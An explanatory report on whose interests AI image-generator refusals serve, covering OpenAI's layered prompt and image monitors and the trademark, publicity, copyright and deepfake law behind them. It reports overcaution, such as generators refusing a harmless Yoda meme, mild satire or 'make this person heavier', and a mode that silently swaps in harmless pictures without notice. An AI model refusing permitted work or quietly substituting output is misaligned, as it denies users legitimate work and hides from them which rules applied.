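# Whose interests do AI image generator refusals protect?

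## What happens when an image generator refuses, and who has a stake in it?

An AI image generator makes a picture from a written description (a prompt) or alters a picture the user uploads. OpenAI builds one into its chatbot ChatGPT, Google sells access to one through its cloud service, and smaller firms such as Black Forest Labs run their own. People now make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). All these companies forbid certain pictures and use software to enforce the ban. A refusal means that a generator declines a request or withholds a finished image.

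Companies tend to describe refusals as safety measures, a description that covers very different cases. Suppose a teenager asks for a picture of a classmate with her clothes removed, a parent asks for a birthday card with a film studio's character on it, and a cartoonist asks for a satirical picture of a religious figure. Instead of a picture, all three may get much the same short notice saying that the request broke the safety rules.

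In the teenager's case, the image would have hurt the classmate it depicted. It would have been an intimate deepfake, meaning a fabricated sexual or undressed image of a real person made without consent. OpenAI acknowledged the "devastating impacts" of such images in a letter to a group of US senators. If the classmate is under 18, the image would also be child sexual abuse material.

The birthday card is harder to object to. The studio might lose only the price of a licensed card, if the parent would otherwise have bought one, although many such cards could add up to a real loss.

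It is difficult to name a victim of the religious satire. Some believers would take offence, and a picture that stirred up hatred against them could do them more harm, but OpenAI tests for hateful images separately. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), which describes the model's risks, safeguards and test results, gives hate its own category and places religious satire under "Other", alongside "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people". If the satire is mild, the company whose product drew it may have the most to lose.

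### The path of one request

When the teenager uploads a photograph of the classmate and types an instruction, a first check compares the request with OpenAI's policies before anything reaches the image model. In April 2026, according to OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, this check used safety classifiers, programs that sort requests into permitted and forbidden. By September, a language model did this instead. OpenAI calls a rejection at this stage an "upstream refusal", and an undisguised request to undress someone should be rejected here.

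If the wording is vague enough to pass, the request moves on to the image system, where a separate "safety reasoning model" examines the text and the photograph. The April card describes a model trained to reason about content policies, and the September card adds "prompt intent". Intent matters for edits because an ordinary school photograph breaks no rule, and the instruction on its own may not either. If the safety reasoning model classifies an input as violating policy, generation stops, which is called input blocking.

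If the monitor finds nothing, the image model draws the picture. The same monitor then inspects the picture and can withhold it, which is called output blocking. The teenager sees a refusal either way, but with output blocking the picture had already been made.

OpenAI measured how much each layer contributes. For the April card, it wrote prompts meant to provoke forbidden images and generated 3,112 pictures, 685 of which an automated grader flagged as breaking policy. The image check would have caught 598 of those, and the prompt check would have caught 529, including 60 that the image check missed. Together they caught 658 and let 27 through. Checking only the prompts would have missed 156, so a good part of the protection comes from checking the images.

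The April card also covers a "thinking mode", in which the system reasons about a request before drawing. OpenAI trained this mode to turn a forbidden request into a harmless picture. Only 6.7% of its images broke policy, against 22.0% in the ordinary mode. The layers then caught a smaller share of the violating images (87.5%, against 96.1%), so in both modes about 99% of all images were either harmless or blocked. Substituting a harmless picture could enforce the same rule as a refusal without counting as one, which makes a company's rules harder to observe from outside. The cartoonist, for example, might receive a respectful portrait of the religious figure and no notice that a rule had applied.

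Other companies have similar systems. Google Cloud explains that its image model may decline in a text reply, or a filter may block the prompt or the finished image. Black Forest Labs' *Why is my prompt getting moderated?* separates "Request Moderated", where the system flags the input before processing, from "Content Moderated", where it flags the output afterwards. Black Forest Labs does not charge for requests flagged at the input stage. It also lets developers set the strictness from 0 (most strict) to 5, with 2 as the default, so the threshold for a refusal depends partly on the application's developer.

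### Why the mechanism does not reveal the reason

Each of these layers compares a request or a picture with a policy. The same monitor can enforce rules that come from a statute, a contract with a studio, an ethical conviction or a press officer's worry, and it applies them all in the same way.

Developers who send requests to OpenAI's models from their own programs see slightly more than ordinary users do, because the system returns an error code. One developer complained on OpenAI's forum, in *Gpt-image-1 Moderation Blocks Prompts Allowed by DALL·E 3 (Pop Culture References)*, that a newer model had blocked a meme the older model had drawn, in which the *Star Wars* character Yoda talks to a robot. The error message attributed the rejection to "our safety system" and carried the code "moderation_blocked". A later forum thread, *API Issue*, records the same code for a picture that the system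 had blocked as sexual. The Yoda prompt contained nothing violent or sexual, so protecting the studio's rights is the most likely reason for the block, but the message doesn't confirm this.

The later error adds two details, the stage ("output") and the category ("sexual"). These help a developer fix a prompt, but they identify the picture's subject without giving the rule's purpose. Google's codes have the same limitation. The "Celebrity" category means that the filter detected a photorealistic celebrity, which Google might block to protect the star's dignity or income, to prevent political deception, or to avoid controversy. Another code stands for "Celebrity or child", so a developer who receives it cannot tell which of the two the filter found.

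The published rules also mix purposes. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, list "non-consensual intimate content" and attempts to infringe intellectual property together under the heading "Protect people". The ban on infringement is on the same line as the ban on cyberattacks. A separate list, on privacy, prohibits using a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". OpenAI also reserves the right to withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect "our service or users or anyone else", which covers every possible beneficiary, including the company.

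### The five parties

The person depicted has the most direct interest, and the classmate is the clearest example. She did not ask for the picture, may not know it exists, and has no account with the company through which to object. Critics of OpenAI's video app Sora argued that controls inside an app are not enough, because most people have "no scalable way" to find fakes of themselves elsewhere on the web or to contest them. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a non-profit that tracks companies' conduct, published their statement together with OpenAI's response.

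The public has an interest in not being fooled. According to the September system card, the new model's greater realism could, without safeguards, produce more convincing deepfakes of "real people, places or events", including political ones. A fake photograph of a bombing could do damage even if it showed no identifiable person. But the public also benefits from satire and commentary, so refusals do not always serve its interest.

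Users have an interest in getting the picture they asked for. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, argued in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025) that companies wrongly treat this interest as trivial. Jang described colleagues asking whether anyone really needs better memes if the same memes could hurt people. Jang thought the question was badly framed because people then have to justify small everyday benefits against hypothetical worst cases. Users also have an interest in avoiding mistaken refusals, meaning refusals of requests that the company's own rules allow or that would harm nobody.

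A rights holder owns a copyright, a trademark or a right in a person's likeness. Studios want control over their characters. After OpenAI released Sora 2 in autumn 2025, the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big American studios, insisted that preventing infringement "remains their [OpenAI's] responsibility – not rightsholders'" (quoted in Piracy Monitor's *OpenAI CEO says Sora 2's content moderation will improve 'soon'*). Some rights holders also have legal claims that go beyond copying, such as tarnishment (harm to a famous trademark through unsavoury associations) and the right of publicity (control over the commercial use of one's name, face or voice).

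One person can belong to two of these groups. Fortune (2025) reported that Creative Artists Agency, which represents Scarlett Johansson and Brad Pitt, withdrew its clients from Sora 2 and said that the app exposed "our clients and their intellectual property to significant risk". Film stars have an interest in not being humiliated by a deepfake and a financial interest in their likeness. The agency's statement covers both interests, and blocking a star's likeness protects both. The classmate has only the first interest and has no agency to represent them.

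The company behind an image generator has its own interest in refusals. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, names three goals: to empower users and developers, to prevent serious harm to people, and to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate" by "protecting it from legal and reputational harm". It adds that these goals can conflict. The third goal is normal for a firm, which has to stay out of court and keep its customers, but its inclusion means that OpenAI treats preventing harm and protecting the company as separate aims.

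### Motive, benefit and effect

A harm-reducing refusal makes an injury to someone outside the company less likely or less severe. The injury can be to income, dignity or safety, so a refusal that spares a studio a real loss counts as harm-reducing, but only in proportion to the loss. Reputational filtering means refusing a request because the image would embarrass the company, whether or not it would injure anyone.

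The two overlap because one is defined by what a refusal does and the other by why the company made it. A generator's refusal to undress the classmate may be both, since it spares her an injury and the company a scandal. A block on mild religious satire may be only reputational filtering. Some refusals are probably neither. Jang recalls that OpenAI's model used to refuse requests such as "make this person heavier", and that these refusals implied that being heavier was offensive. No one was in obvious danger, and it is hard to imagine the image causing bad press. Jang's team had begun to ask whether such discomfort came from their own "personal opinions or preferences" or from a potential for real-world harm.

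Much confusion about refusals comes from treating three questions as one: what motivated a rule, whom it benefits, and whether it works. Each question needs different evidence.

Motive is the hardest to establish. Jang concedes in a candid essay that broad restrictions "always feel safest (and easiest!)", but this is one insider's account of one launch. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), dozens of people have written text for the *Model Spec*, and staff from safety, legal, communications and other departments weigh in. A rule written this way may have no single motive, because a lawyer and a safety researcher can support the same sentence for different reasons. According to the same article, the *Model Spec*'s opening goals are not direct instructions to the model but should help to settle ambiguous cases. OpenAI's concern for its licence to operate could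 therefore tip a borderline decision, although this is an inference from the general framework, not a record of how the company wrote any particular rule about images.

Whom a rule benefits does not depend on why a company adopted it. It depends on who would have been worse off without the rule and who is in a position to use it. A company might ban undressed pictures of real people only because it fears bad press, and the ban would protect the classmate as much as one adopted on principle. A company may also sincerely want to give everyone control over their likeness, yet build a control that mostly helps people who have agents to operate it.

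The system cards measure how reliably OpenAI's software enforces its rules, not how much harm the rules prevent. OpenAI's grader assessed whether each image broke OpenAI's policy, taking the consensus of ten judgements, but not whether the image would have injured anyone. In the September card, a blocked piece of religious satire and a blocked compromising picture of a real person count as the same kind of success, in the same row of results. OpenAI wrote the test prompts to be difficult, and they do not reflect everyday use. The figures also cannot show what users did after a refusal. If the teenager gets his picture from another generator, the classmate is no better off, even though OpenAI's filter blocked the request.

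## What do trademark, publicity and deepfake laws require image generators to block?

Few trademark, publicity or deepfake laws require an image generator to refuse a request. Most make someone liable once a picture is made, sold or published, and to avoid that liability, companies refuse some requests. How much a company has to block therefore depends on whether an injured party can sue the company or only the user who asked for the picture. American law matters most because OpenAI, Google and Midjourney are American companies, although an English court has given one of the few full judgments on generated images.

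Copyright law covers the parent's birthday card, and laws on sexual images cover the teenager's image of an undressed classmate. No American law requires anyone to block the cartoonist's mild religious satire, which the First Amendment protects. Brands and celebrities also have claims under trademark law and the right of publicity. A company might have these claims in mind when it refuses a joke about a soft drink or a portrait of a film star.

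### Tarnishing a famous brand

A trademark is a name, logo or other sign that identifies who makes a product. In an ordinary infringement case, the owner has to show that the defendant's use is likely to confuse buyers, which a joke picture of a burger chain's mascot rarely does. The owner of a famous mark can also sue for dilution, which requires no confusion. One form of dilution, called tarnishment, is the legal rule most likely to justify refusing a picture because it makes a brand look bad.

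Under the federal statute, 15 U.S.C. § 1125(c), the owner must prove that its mark is famous, that the other mark is similar, and that the association between them is likely to damage the famous mark's reputation, according to the Ninth Circuit's *VIP Products, LLC v. Jack Daniel's Properties* (2026). A mark is famous if the general American public widely recognizes it, so a logo known only to cyclists does not qualify. The owner does not have to show financial loss. The usual remedy is an injunction, a court order to stop.

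To protect free speech, Congress excluded fair use (including parody and criticism of the mark's owner), news reporting and commentary, and any noncommercial use. The fair-use exclusion extends to "facilitation of such fair use", which should help a company whose software draws a parody at a user's request. The fair-use exclusion does not cover people who use the mark as a brand for their own goods.

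The best-known recent dispute involved Bad Spaniels, a squeaky dog toy from VIP Products. It is shaped like a bottle of Jack Daniel's whiskey, with "Old No. 2 On Your Tennessee Carpet" in place of the usual label. In *Jack Daniel's v. VIP Products* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the noncommercial exclusion does not protect a parody that its maker uses as a brand for its own goods. VIP had used Bad Spaniels this way, so it lost that defence. The Court did not decide whether the toy tarnished the Jack Daniel's brand, but a trial court then found that it did and banned the toy in 2025.

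In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, threw out the ban and ordered judgment for VIP. The court compared the marks one at a time. Jack Daniel's had proved fame only for its name and the look of its packaging, so the court left the joke on "Old No. 7" out of the comparison. It found that neither the name "Bad Spaniels" nor the look of the toy was unsavoury in itself. The whiskey maker's expert had never studied the toy, relying instead on general research about the disgust people feel when they associate food or drink with excrement. The judges called applying this research to a dog toy "pure conjecture". They also held that courts must take an obvious parody into account, since consumers are likely to see it as a joke.

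Someone who generates a rude picture of a mascot and posts it for friends is in a stronger position than VIP was, because they sell nothing under the mark and can still rely on the noncommercial exclusion. Even sellers of parodies now have good prospects. The law professor Eric Goldman writes in his blog post *It's Hard for Parodic Products to Tarnish Famous Trademarks* (2026) that trademark owners face an "uphill challenge" if the new standard lasts, and he suggests that Jack Daniel's spent so much on the case to intimidate future parodists. VIP needed more than ten years of litigation to win, and an AI company may well refuse a picture rather than defend it for that long.

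The Ninth Circuit noted that a famous mark may still count as tarnished when it appears on pornographic, illegal or shoddy products, and cited a 1979 case that the Dallas Cowboys Cheerleaders won against a pornographic film. Even then, liability would normally fall on the person selling the product. Under *Inwood v. Ives*, a 1982 Supreme Court case, a supplier shares liability for someone else's trademark infringement if it encourages the infringement or keeps supplying a person it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing. In a 2010 case about counterfeit Tiffany jewellery on eBay, an appeals court held that eBay's general awareness that some sellers were offering counterfeits was not enough to make it liable.

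Dilution claims against AI companies, mostly about text, have had mixed results at best. In December 2025 a judge in the Southern District of New York dismissed part of the publisher Ziff Davis's dilution claim against OpenAI and let the rest proceed (*In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025). In August 2026 the same judge dismissed the dilution claims of the *New York Times* and the *Daily News* with prejudice, so the newspapers cannot bring them again, according to *Judge Stein denies news plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026).

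The English case did concern pictures. Getty Images licenses photographs and prints its name across the previews as a watermark. Early versions of Stability AI's image model, Stable Diffusion, sometimes added that watermark to new pictures. Getty sued under three provisions of the Trade Marks Act 1994, as the law firm Wiggin (2025) explains. Sections 10(1) and 10(2) cover identical and confusingly similar signs. Section 10(3) protects marks with a reputation against unfair exploitation or damage, and is the nearest British equivalent of dilution.

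In November 2025 the High Court found a few historic infringements involving watermarks but rejected the claim under section 10(3), according to Mondaq's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Mondaq expects future claimants to need clear evidence that ties a sign to a particular version of a model and to how people actually use that model. Stability was liable for the watermarks even though users had typed the prompts, so toolmakers cannot assume that responsibility always passes to the user. But a company could comply with this ruling by removing stray watermarks, and the ruling gives it no reason to refuse unflattering pictures of brands.

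The judge refused Stability permission to appeal the trademark finding, so Stability would have to ask the Court of Appeal directly, according to IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*. Getty got permission to appeal on a separate copyright question, whether supplying the model itself infringed its rights. It was due to argue this in the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

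Getty had originally also complained that the model's output copied its photographs. Stability blocked the prompts that had produced the copies, although no court had ordered it to, and Getty abandoned the claim. *Secondary ruling in Getty's UK showdown with Stability AI*, by the law firm Simkins, explains that the block had made it difficult to prove any loss. The refusals therefore helped Stability to end that part of the lawsuit.

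### A person's name, face and voice

The right of publicity comes from state law, and most but not all states have some version of it, as Rosenberg notes in *Forgiveness Before Permission*. Under section 3344 of California's Civil Code, any living person, famous or not, can sue someone who knowingly uses their name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness in products or advertising without consent. The defendant owes the person's losses or $750, whichever is greater, plus any profits from the use. News, public affairs, sports coverage and political campaigns are exempt.

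A fan who generates a portrait of a singer and hangs it on the bedroom wall has not broken this law, but one who prints it on T-shirts for sale may well have. It is less clear whether the company behind the generator breaks the law. It charges for a service that can draw the singer, among countless other things, and a lawyer could argue that this puts the singer's likeness in a product. The statute dates from 1971 and does not settle that question. A company takes a bigger risk if it markets particular identities. In 2025 a federal judge in New York let voice actors pursue claims under state law against Lovo, a company they accused of selling AI clones of their voices.

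California also has a free-speech defence for transformative work. In 2001 the state's Supreme Court ruled against an artist who sold T-shirts with a realistic charcoal drawing of the comedy trio the Three Stooges, because the drawing added nothing significant to their likeness. Two years later it protected a comic book that had turned the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter into half-human, half-worm villains. A photorealistic portrait is therefore riskier to sell than a caricature. Google's filter for photorealistic celebrities partly matches this distinction, but it can block private and newsworthy pictures that the California statute allows.

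Publicity rights after death vary even more between states. They last 70 years in California and 40 in New York. Marilyn Monroe's estate cannot claim the Californian right, because a federal appeals court held in 2012 that she had been a New York resident when she died, and New York recognised no such right at the time. Georgia's Supreme Court ruled in 1982 that the heirs of Martin Luther King Jr. could stop a company from selling plastic busts of him. To block only the dead people whose heirs have a legal claim, a generator company would need to know where each of them had lived.

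Since January 2025, California has also had a rule written with AI in mind. Anyone who makes or distributes a realistic digital replica of a dead celebrity in a film, video or sound recording without the heirs' consent owes at least $10,000. The rule exempts news, criticism, satire and parody, among other uses, and does not cover still pictures. OpenAI's Sora 2 nevertheless allowed depictions of dead celebrities, and according to Rosenberg, OpenAI offered estates an opt-out after "disrespectful depictions" of King had spread. Some of those clips may have qualified as satire, but for the others, OpenAI was arguably blocking less than California law required.

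Tennessee's law covers toolmakers directly. The ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security Act), in force since July 2024, added voices to the state's existing protection for names and likenesses. It also made people liable for distributing software whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a person's likeness or voice without authorisation. That covers a website built to clone singers, but probably not a general image generator with many other uses. Record companies can sue on behalf of artists under exclusive contract. The right lasts for at least ten years after death, and longer if the heirs keep using it commercially. News, satire and parody are exempt to the extent that the First Amendment protects them.

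The NO FAKES Act, which Congress has been considering, would give every individual, not only celebrities, a federal right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness. People and companies that produce or distribute unauthorised replicas would be liable, according to the lawyer Kirsten Donaldson (*Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026 (Senator Blackburn's office, *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, 2026), and the House has its own version (Rep. Salazar's office, *Rep. Salazar's NO FAKES Act Advances Out of Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026).

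Senators Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised free-speech concerns about the bill, and Alex Padilla pointed to the obligations it would place on digital platforms, though all four voted for it, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*. The committee vote imposes no duties, because both houses must pass a bill before it becomes law. The version introduced in 2025 limited toolmakers' liability to products primarily designed to make unauthorised replicas, much as Tennessee's law does. If that limit survives, the act might not require a general-purpose image generator to block every famous face.

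### Famous characters

Copyright gives the owner of a distinctive character the exclusive right to copy it and to make new works from it. It puts generator companies at greater risk than the other property laws do, because the owner does not have to prove confusion or damage to a reputation and can claim up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully infringed.

The main exception is fair use. Courts consider the purpose of the new work, the nature of the original, how much the new work takes, and the effect on the market for the original. Parody often qualifies, while a plain copy that competes with licensed merchandise usually doesn't. The parent's birthday card is less clear, since it is private and earns nothing but may replace a card the studio would have licensed. Copyright also expires. Since 2024, anyone in the United States has been free to draw the 1928 version of Mickey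 Mouse from *Steamboat Willie*, but not later versions.

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, a subscription image generator, in June 2025. Warner Bros. sued in September, citing pictures of Batman, Bugs Bunny and Tom and Jerry, and the court combined the cases in November, according to Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman*. The studios accuse Midjourney of direct infringement (making illegal copies itself) and secondary infringement (being responsible for copies its users made).

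The direct infringement claim covers both training and output. Midjourney chose the training pictures without any user's involvement, and Brooklyn Law School considers this the stronger basis for the claim. Midjourney can argue that users make the output copies by typing prompts. Refusing prompts cannot undo any infringement during training, so filters matter only for the output.

Secondary liability can arise in two ways. A company commits contributory infringement if it knowingly induces or assists someone else's copying. It is vicariously liable if it profits directly from the copying and has the right and ability to control it. Disney and Universal argue in their complaint that Midjourney already uses technical measures to block nudity and violence, and could use similar ones to block their characters.

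The studios' argument is strongest on vicarious liability, because a company whose software already inspects prompts cannot easily claim that it has no control. But the studios overlook that a nudity filter only has to recognise what a picture contains, while a character filter also has to take account of who owns the character, whether the copyright has expired, whether the owner has granted a licence, and whether the picture is a parody. A filter could instead block every recognisable character, as OpenAI's system may have done with the harmless Yoda meme, but it would then refuse many lawful pictures. The studios' reasoning is also awkward for generator companies, because it turns a filter built to protect people into evidence that the company should have been protecting property too.

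Midjourney says it cannot police tens of millions of users and relies on notices from copyright owners, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*. It also claims fair use and, in Warner's lawsuit, the "safe harbour" that protects online services if they remove infringing material when they learn of it. According to Brooklyn Law School, the safe harbour probably doesn't apply, because Congress designed it for services that host other people's uploads, and Midjourney generates the pictures itself.

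In March 2026 the Supreme Court limited providers' liability for their customers' copying, in a case involving the internet provider Cox. The decision strengthened Midjourney's position on contributory infringement. In July Midjourney asked the court hearing the studios' lawsuit to reject their contributory claim. It argued that a service is not liable merely because some users exploit it and that the studios had not alleged "affirmative encouragement", according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). The studios answered that the decision still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. They added that Midjourney's motion did not address vicarious liability, according to MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright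 case against Midjourney* (2026).

Another AI case suggests how courts may apply the Cox decision. A court refused to dismiss a contributory claim against the chipmaker NVIDIA, whose software toolkit allegedly included scripts that fetched a dataset containing pirated books. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox*, the case centred on those scripts, not the toolkit as a whole. Midjourney's closest counterpart to the scripts may be its "Explore" page, which Warner alleges promotes the service with pictures of famous characters. If other courts follow this approach, promoting such pictures could put a company at greater legal risk than failing to block them.

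By mid-October 2026 the judge had not ruled on Midjourney's motion, so the case has not yet established whether American copyright law requires a generator to block Batman. On 29 September, a magistrate judge approved an agreement under which Midjourney must give the studios' lawyers a complete copy of the data used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model (PayAuthors, 2026, *Magistrate judge approves a protocol*). Some companies avoid the copyright question with licences, as OpenAI did with Disney in December 2025.

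### Sexual images of real people

Federal law on child sexual abuse imagery is the strictest of these laws, and it applies to companies as well as users. It covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from those of a real minor in sexually explicit conduct, and altered images that appear to show an identifiable minor in such conduct. A separate provision covers obscene drawings and cartoons of minors, even imaginary ones. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a broader ban on virtual imagery, partly because making it harmed no child. Congress passed the current, narrower rules in 2003.

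These crimes require knowledge. An online service that learns of apparent abuse imagery must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, but federal law does not require the service to search for it. The operator of an unfiltered generator could therefore claim not to have known about a particular picture. That defence would become harder to believe with every report the operator received, and it would not help the children. In practice a company has to block such requests, although no statute requires a filter.

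The Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, also protects adults. It criminalizes knowingly publishing an intimate picture of an identifiable person without consent, including a "digital forgery" that a reasonable viewer could not tell from a real picture. If the forgery shows an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher intended or caused harm and that the picture is not a matter of public concern. If it shows a minor, they must prove intent to humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually. The maximum prison sentence is two years for pictures of adults and three for pictures of minors.

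Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' content have also had to give victims a way to request a picture's removal. After receiving a valid request, a platform has 48 hours to take the picture down and must make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these duties.

Both parts of the act concern publication, not generation. Suppose the classmate is 18. If the teenager generates an undressed picture of her and keeps it on his phone, neither he nor the generator company has broken the Take It Down Act. If he posts it, he has probably committed a crime, and the website must remove it when she asks. The generator company has a duty to remove such pictures only if it also runs a public forum, as X does. X's built-in generator, Grok, has drawn legal action over such pictures. Federal law gives the classmate a remedy after publication but does not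 require the company to block the request.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it an offence to create or request an intimate deepfake of an adult. Since January 2026, California has allowed the person depicted to sue anyone who knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids the disclosure of such images. A toolmaker that ignored repeated warnings might be liable under the California law.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act can also make it harder for a private person to sue a company than for a studio. It protects online services from most lawsuits over content that other people provide, but it exempts intellectual property claims and federal crimes. It might therefore block the classmate's claim for invasion of privacy, but not Disney's copyright claim. It is unclear how far this protection extends to image generators, because a company whose own model drew the picture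 may have provided the content itself.

### Where companies block more or less than the law asks

The comparison below is approximate, because companies do not publish everything they block and the duties under copyright law are still in dispute.

| Area of law | What American law asks of a generator company | What companies commonly do | More or less than the law asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trademark tarnishment | Not to encourage or knowingly assist people who sell goods under a tarnishing mark | OpenAI bans intellectual property infringement in general terms | **More**, if filters stop noncommercial jokes and parodies |
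| Right of publicity, living people | Not to use a likeness in products or advertising without consent; position on users' pictures unclear | Google's filter can block photorealistic celebrities | **More**, for private, newsworthy or satirical pictures |
| Right of publicity, dead people | Varies by state; California requires consent for realistic replicas in video and sound, with exceptions for satire and news | Sora 2 allowed dead celebrities and later let estates opt out | **Less**, for videos outside the exceptions |
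| Copyright in characters | Not to infringe or induce infringement; duty to filter users' requests unresolved | OpenAI's system blocked a Yoda meme; Midjourney drew Batman, according to Warner | **More**, for fair use and expired copyrights; **less**, if the studios win |
| Child sexual abuse imagery | Not to produce or distribute it knowingly, and to report known cases | Large companies ban it and screen for it | **More**, because federal law requires no search; **less**, wherever a company knowingly lets it through |
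| Intimate deepfakes of adults | No federal duty to refuse; platforms must remove published pictures on request | OpenAI bans them and checks both prompts and pictures | **More** than federal law, though some state and foreign laws go further |
| Mild religious satire | Nothing | OpenAI tests whether its safeguards catch it | **More** |

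## Who decides whether a real person can be depicted?

American law gives companies wide discretion over whether their generators may depict a living politician or a dead singer. OpenAI has changed its policy several times. It first tried to block all public figures, then let users depict any adult public figure who had not objected (an opt-out). For its video app, Sora, it required living people to consent first (an opt-in).

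| Period | OpenAI tool | Default for public figures | Who could change the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until March 2025 | DALL·E | Blocked | Nobody |
| From March 2025 | GPT-4o image generator in ChatGPT | Adults allowed | The person, by opting out |
| September 2025 to April 2026 | Sora 2, living people | Blocked | The person, by opting in |
| September 2025 to April 2026 | Sora 2, dead people | Allowed | Estates, by opting out (from October 2025) |
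| Late 2026 | ChatGPT's current image generator | No general block, but a ban on deceptive likenesses | The person, by consenting; unclear whether the opt-out survives |

### From a ban to an opt-out

DALL·E was the series of image generators that ChatGPT used before March 2025. In January 2024, OpenAI (2024) said that DALL·E declined requests for pictures of real people, including election candidates, as part of the company's work against deceptive uses such as deepfakes. OpenAI later estimated that in the month before the US election ChatGPT had rejected more than 250,000 requests for pictures of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, JD Vance, Joe Biden and Tim Walz. That count doesn't separate forged news photographs from jokes, so we can't use it to measure how much deception the ban prevented.

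A small test from the same year suggests that OpenAI's filters did some good. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, gave three generators 20 prompts based on false stories. DALL·E produced 2 misleading pictures, Midjourney produced 9, and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced 16. However, the ban on real people was only one of the differences between the generators.

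OpenAI dropped its ban on depicting adult public figures when it replaced DALL·E with a more capable generator. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) says these images must still follow OpenAI's rules on sexual, violent, hateful and other forbidden content. Adult public figures could opt out of being depicted, and OpenAI still tried to block photorealistic pictures of public figures under 18. OpenAI said it made the change because the old rule had prevented speech in "educational, historical, satirical and political" settings. It named no outside party that had asked for the change.

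In the same document, OpenAI took the opposite approach to artists. Citing concerns in the creative community, it added an automatic refusal for pictures in the style of a living artist. This protected an illustrator's style from the first day, whereas an actor had to ask OpenAI to protect their face. OpenAI called its treatment of artists "conservative", and it could have treated faces the same way.

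At the launch, the technology news site BGR complained that nobody had explained where or how to opt out, and asked why OpenAI had not announced a list before releasing the generator. A form existed by July, and OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) linked to it for "public figures who wish for their depiction not to be generated".

### Consent for the living but not for the dead

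OpenAI was stricter with video. In its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), published with the app on 30 September, OpenAI said Sora would not make videos of public figures from a written prompt and would block videos of any other real person who had not consented. Users consented by recording themselves through a feature called "cameo" and choosing who else could use their likeness. They could withdraw permission at any time and see every video that included them, even other people's drafts, according to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025). OpenAI justified the rule by citing the realism of Sora's video and sound, and again did not name anyone who had asked for it.

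Neither document mentions an exception for dead people, but the app had one. NPR's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after ‘disrespectful depictions’* reports that users made fake footage of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy, Kurt Cobain and Malcolm X. Videos of the comedian Robin Williams, who had died 11 years earlier, spread so widely that his daughter Zelda asked the public to stop sending them to her. Eight days after the launch, an OpenAI spokesperson defended the exception by citing "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025). The spokesperson said representatives of the "recently deceased" could ask OpenAI to block a likeness, but the company did not clarify what "recently" meant.

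The estate of Martin Luther King Jr. complained as well. NPR reported that some videos showed King stealing from a grocery store or speeding away from the police, and others showed him saying racist things. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025) describes one that showed him swearing during his most famous speech. On 16 October, 16 days after the launch, OpenAI and the estate announced that the company had paused all videos of King "at King, Inc.'s request" (Graves, 2025, *OpenAI Announces New “Guardrails” for Sora Following Backlash over Historical Figures*).

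King died in 1968, so the offer to families of the recently deceased could hardly have covered him. OpenAI now held that famous people and their relatives should have the final say over how others depict them, and it invited requests from estates without mentioning a time limit. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*, it was unclear who would count as a public or historical figure, or whether each family would have to apply separately.

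A lawsuit would have taken longer than sixteen days, but the videos had already spread across social media by then. OpenAI had foreseen the danger to living people and built a consent system for them, so its treatment of the dead looks deliberate. Kristelia García, a law professor at Georgetown, told NPR that this fitted the company's approach of "asking forgiveness, not permission". She added that a company may face "little legal downside" if it waits for someone to complain, because the right of publicity varies so much between states.

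### Bryan Cranston and the actors' union

OpenAI already required people to opt in before Sora could depict them, but it was not enforcing this rule. Early users generated the face and voice of Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, although he had never opted in. He complained to the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October, 20 days after the launch, SAG-AFTRA (2025) released a joint statement with Cranston, OpenAI, two large talent agencies and the agents' trade association. Cranston said he was worried for "all performers whose work and identity can be misused in this way". OpenAI expressed regret for the "unintentional generations" and said it had strengthened its guardrails.

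The agencies had been campaigning for weeks. In a statement quoted by MPR News (2025), United Talent Agency demanded compensation as well as control. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that it and Creative Artists Agency had opted their clients out of Sora. This should have been unnecessary, because the app required living people to opt in. Either the agencies had not understood the rule, or they did not trust OpenAI's filters, in which case Cranston's experience proved them right.

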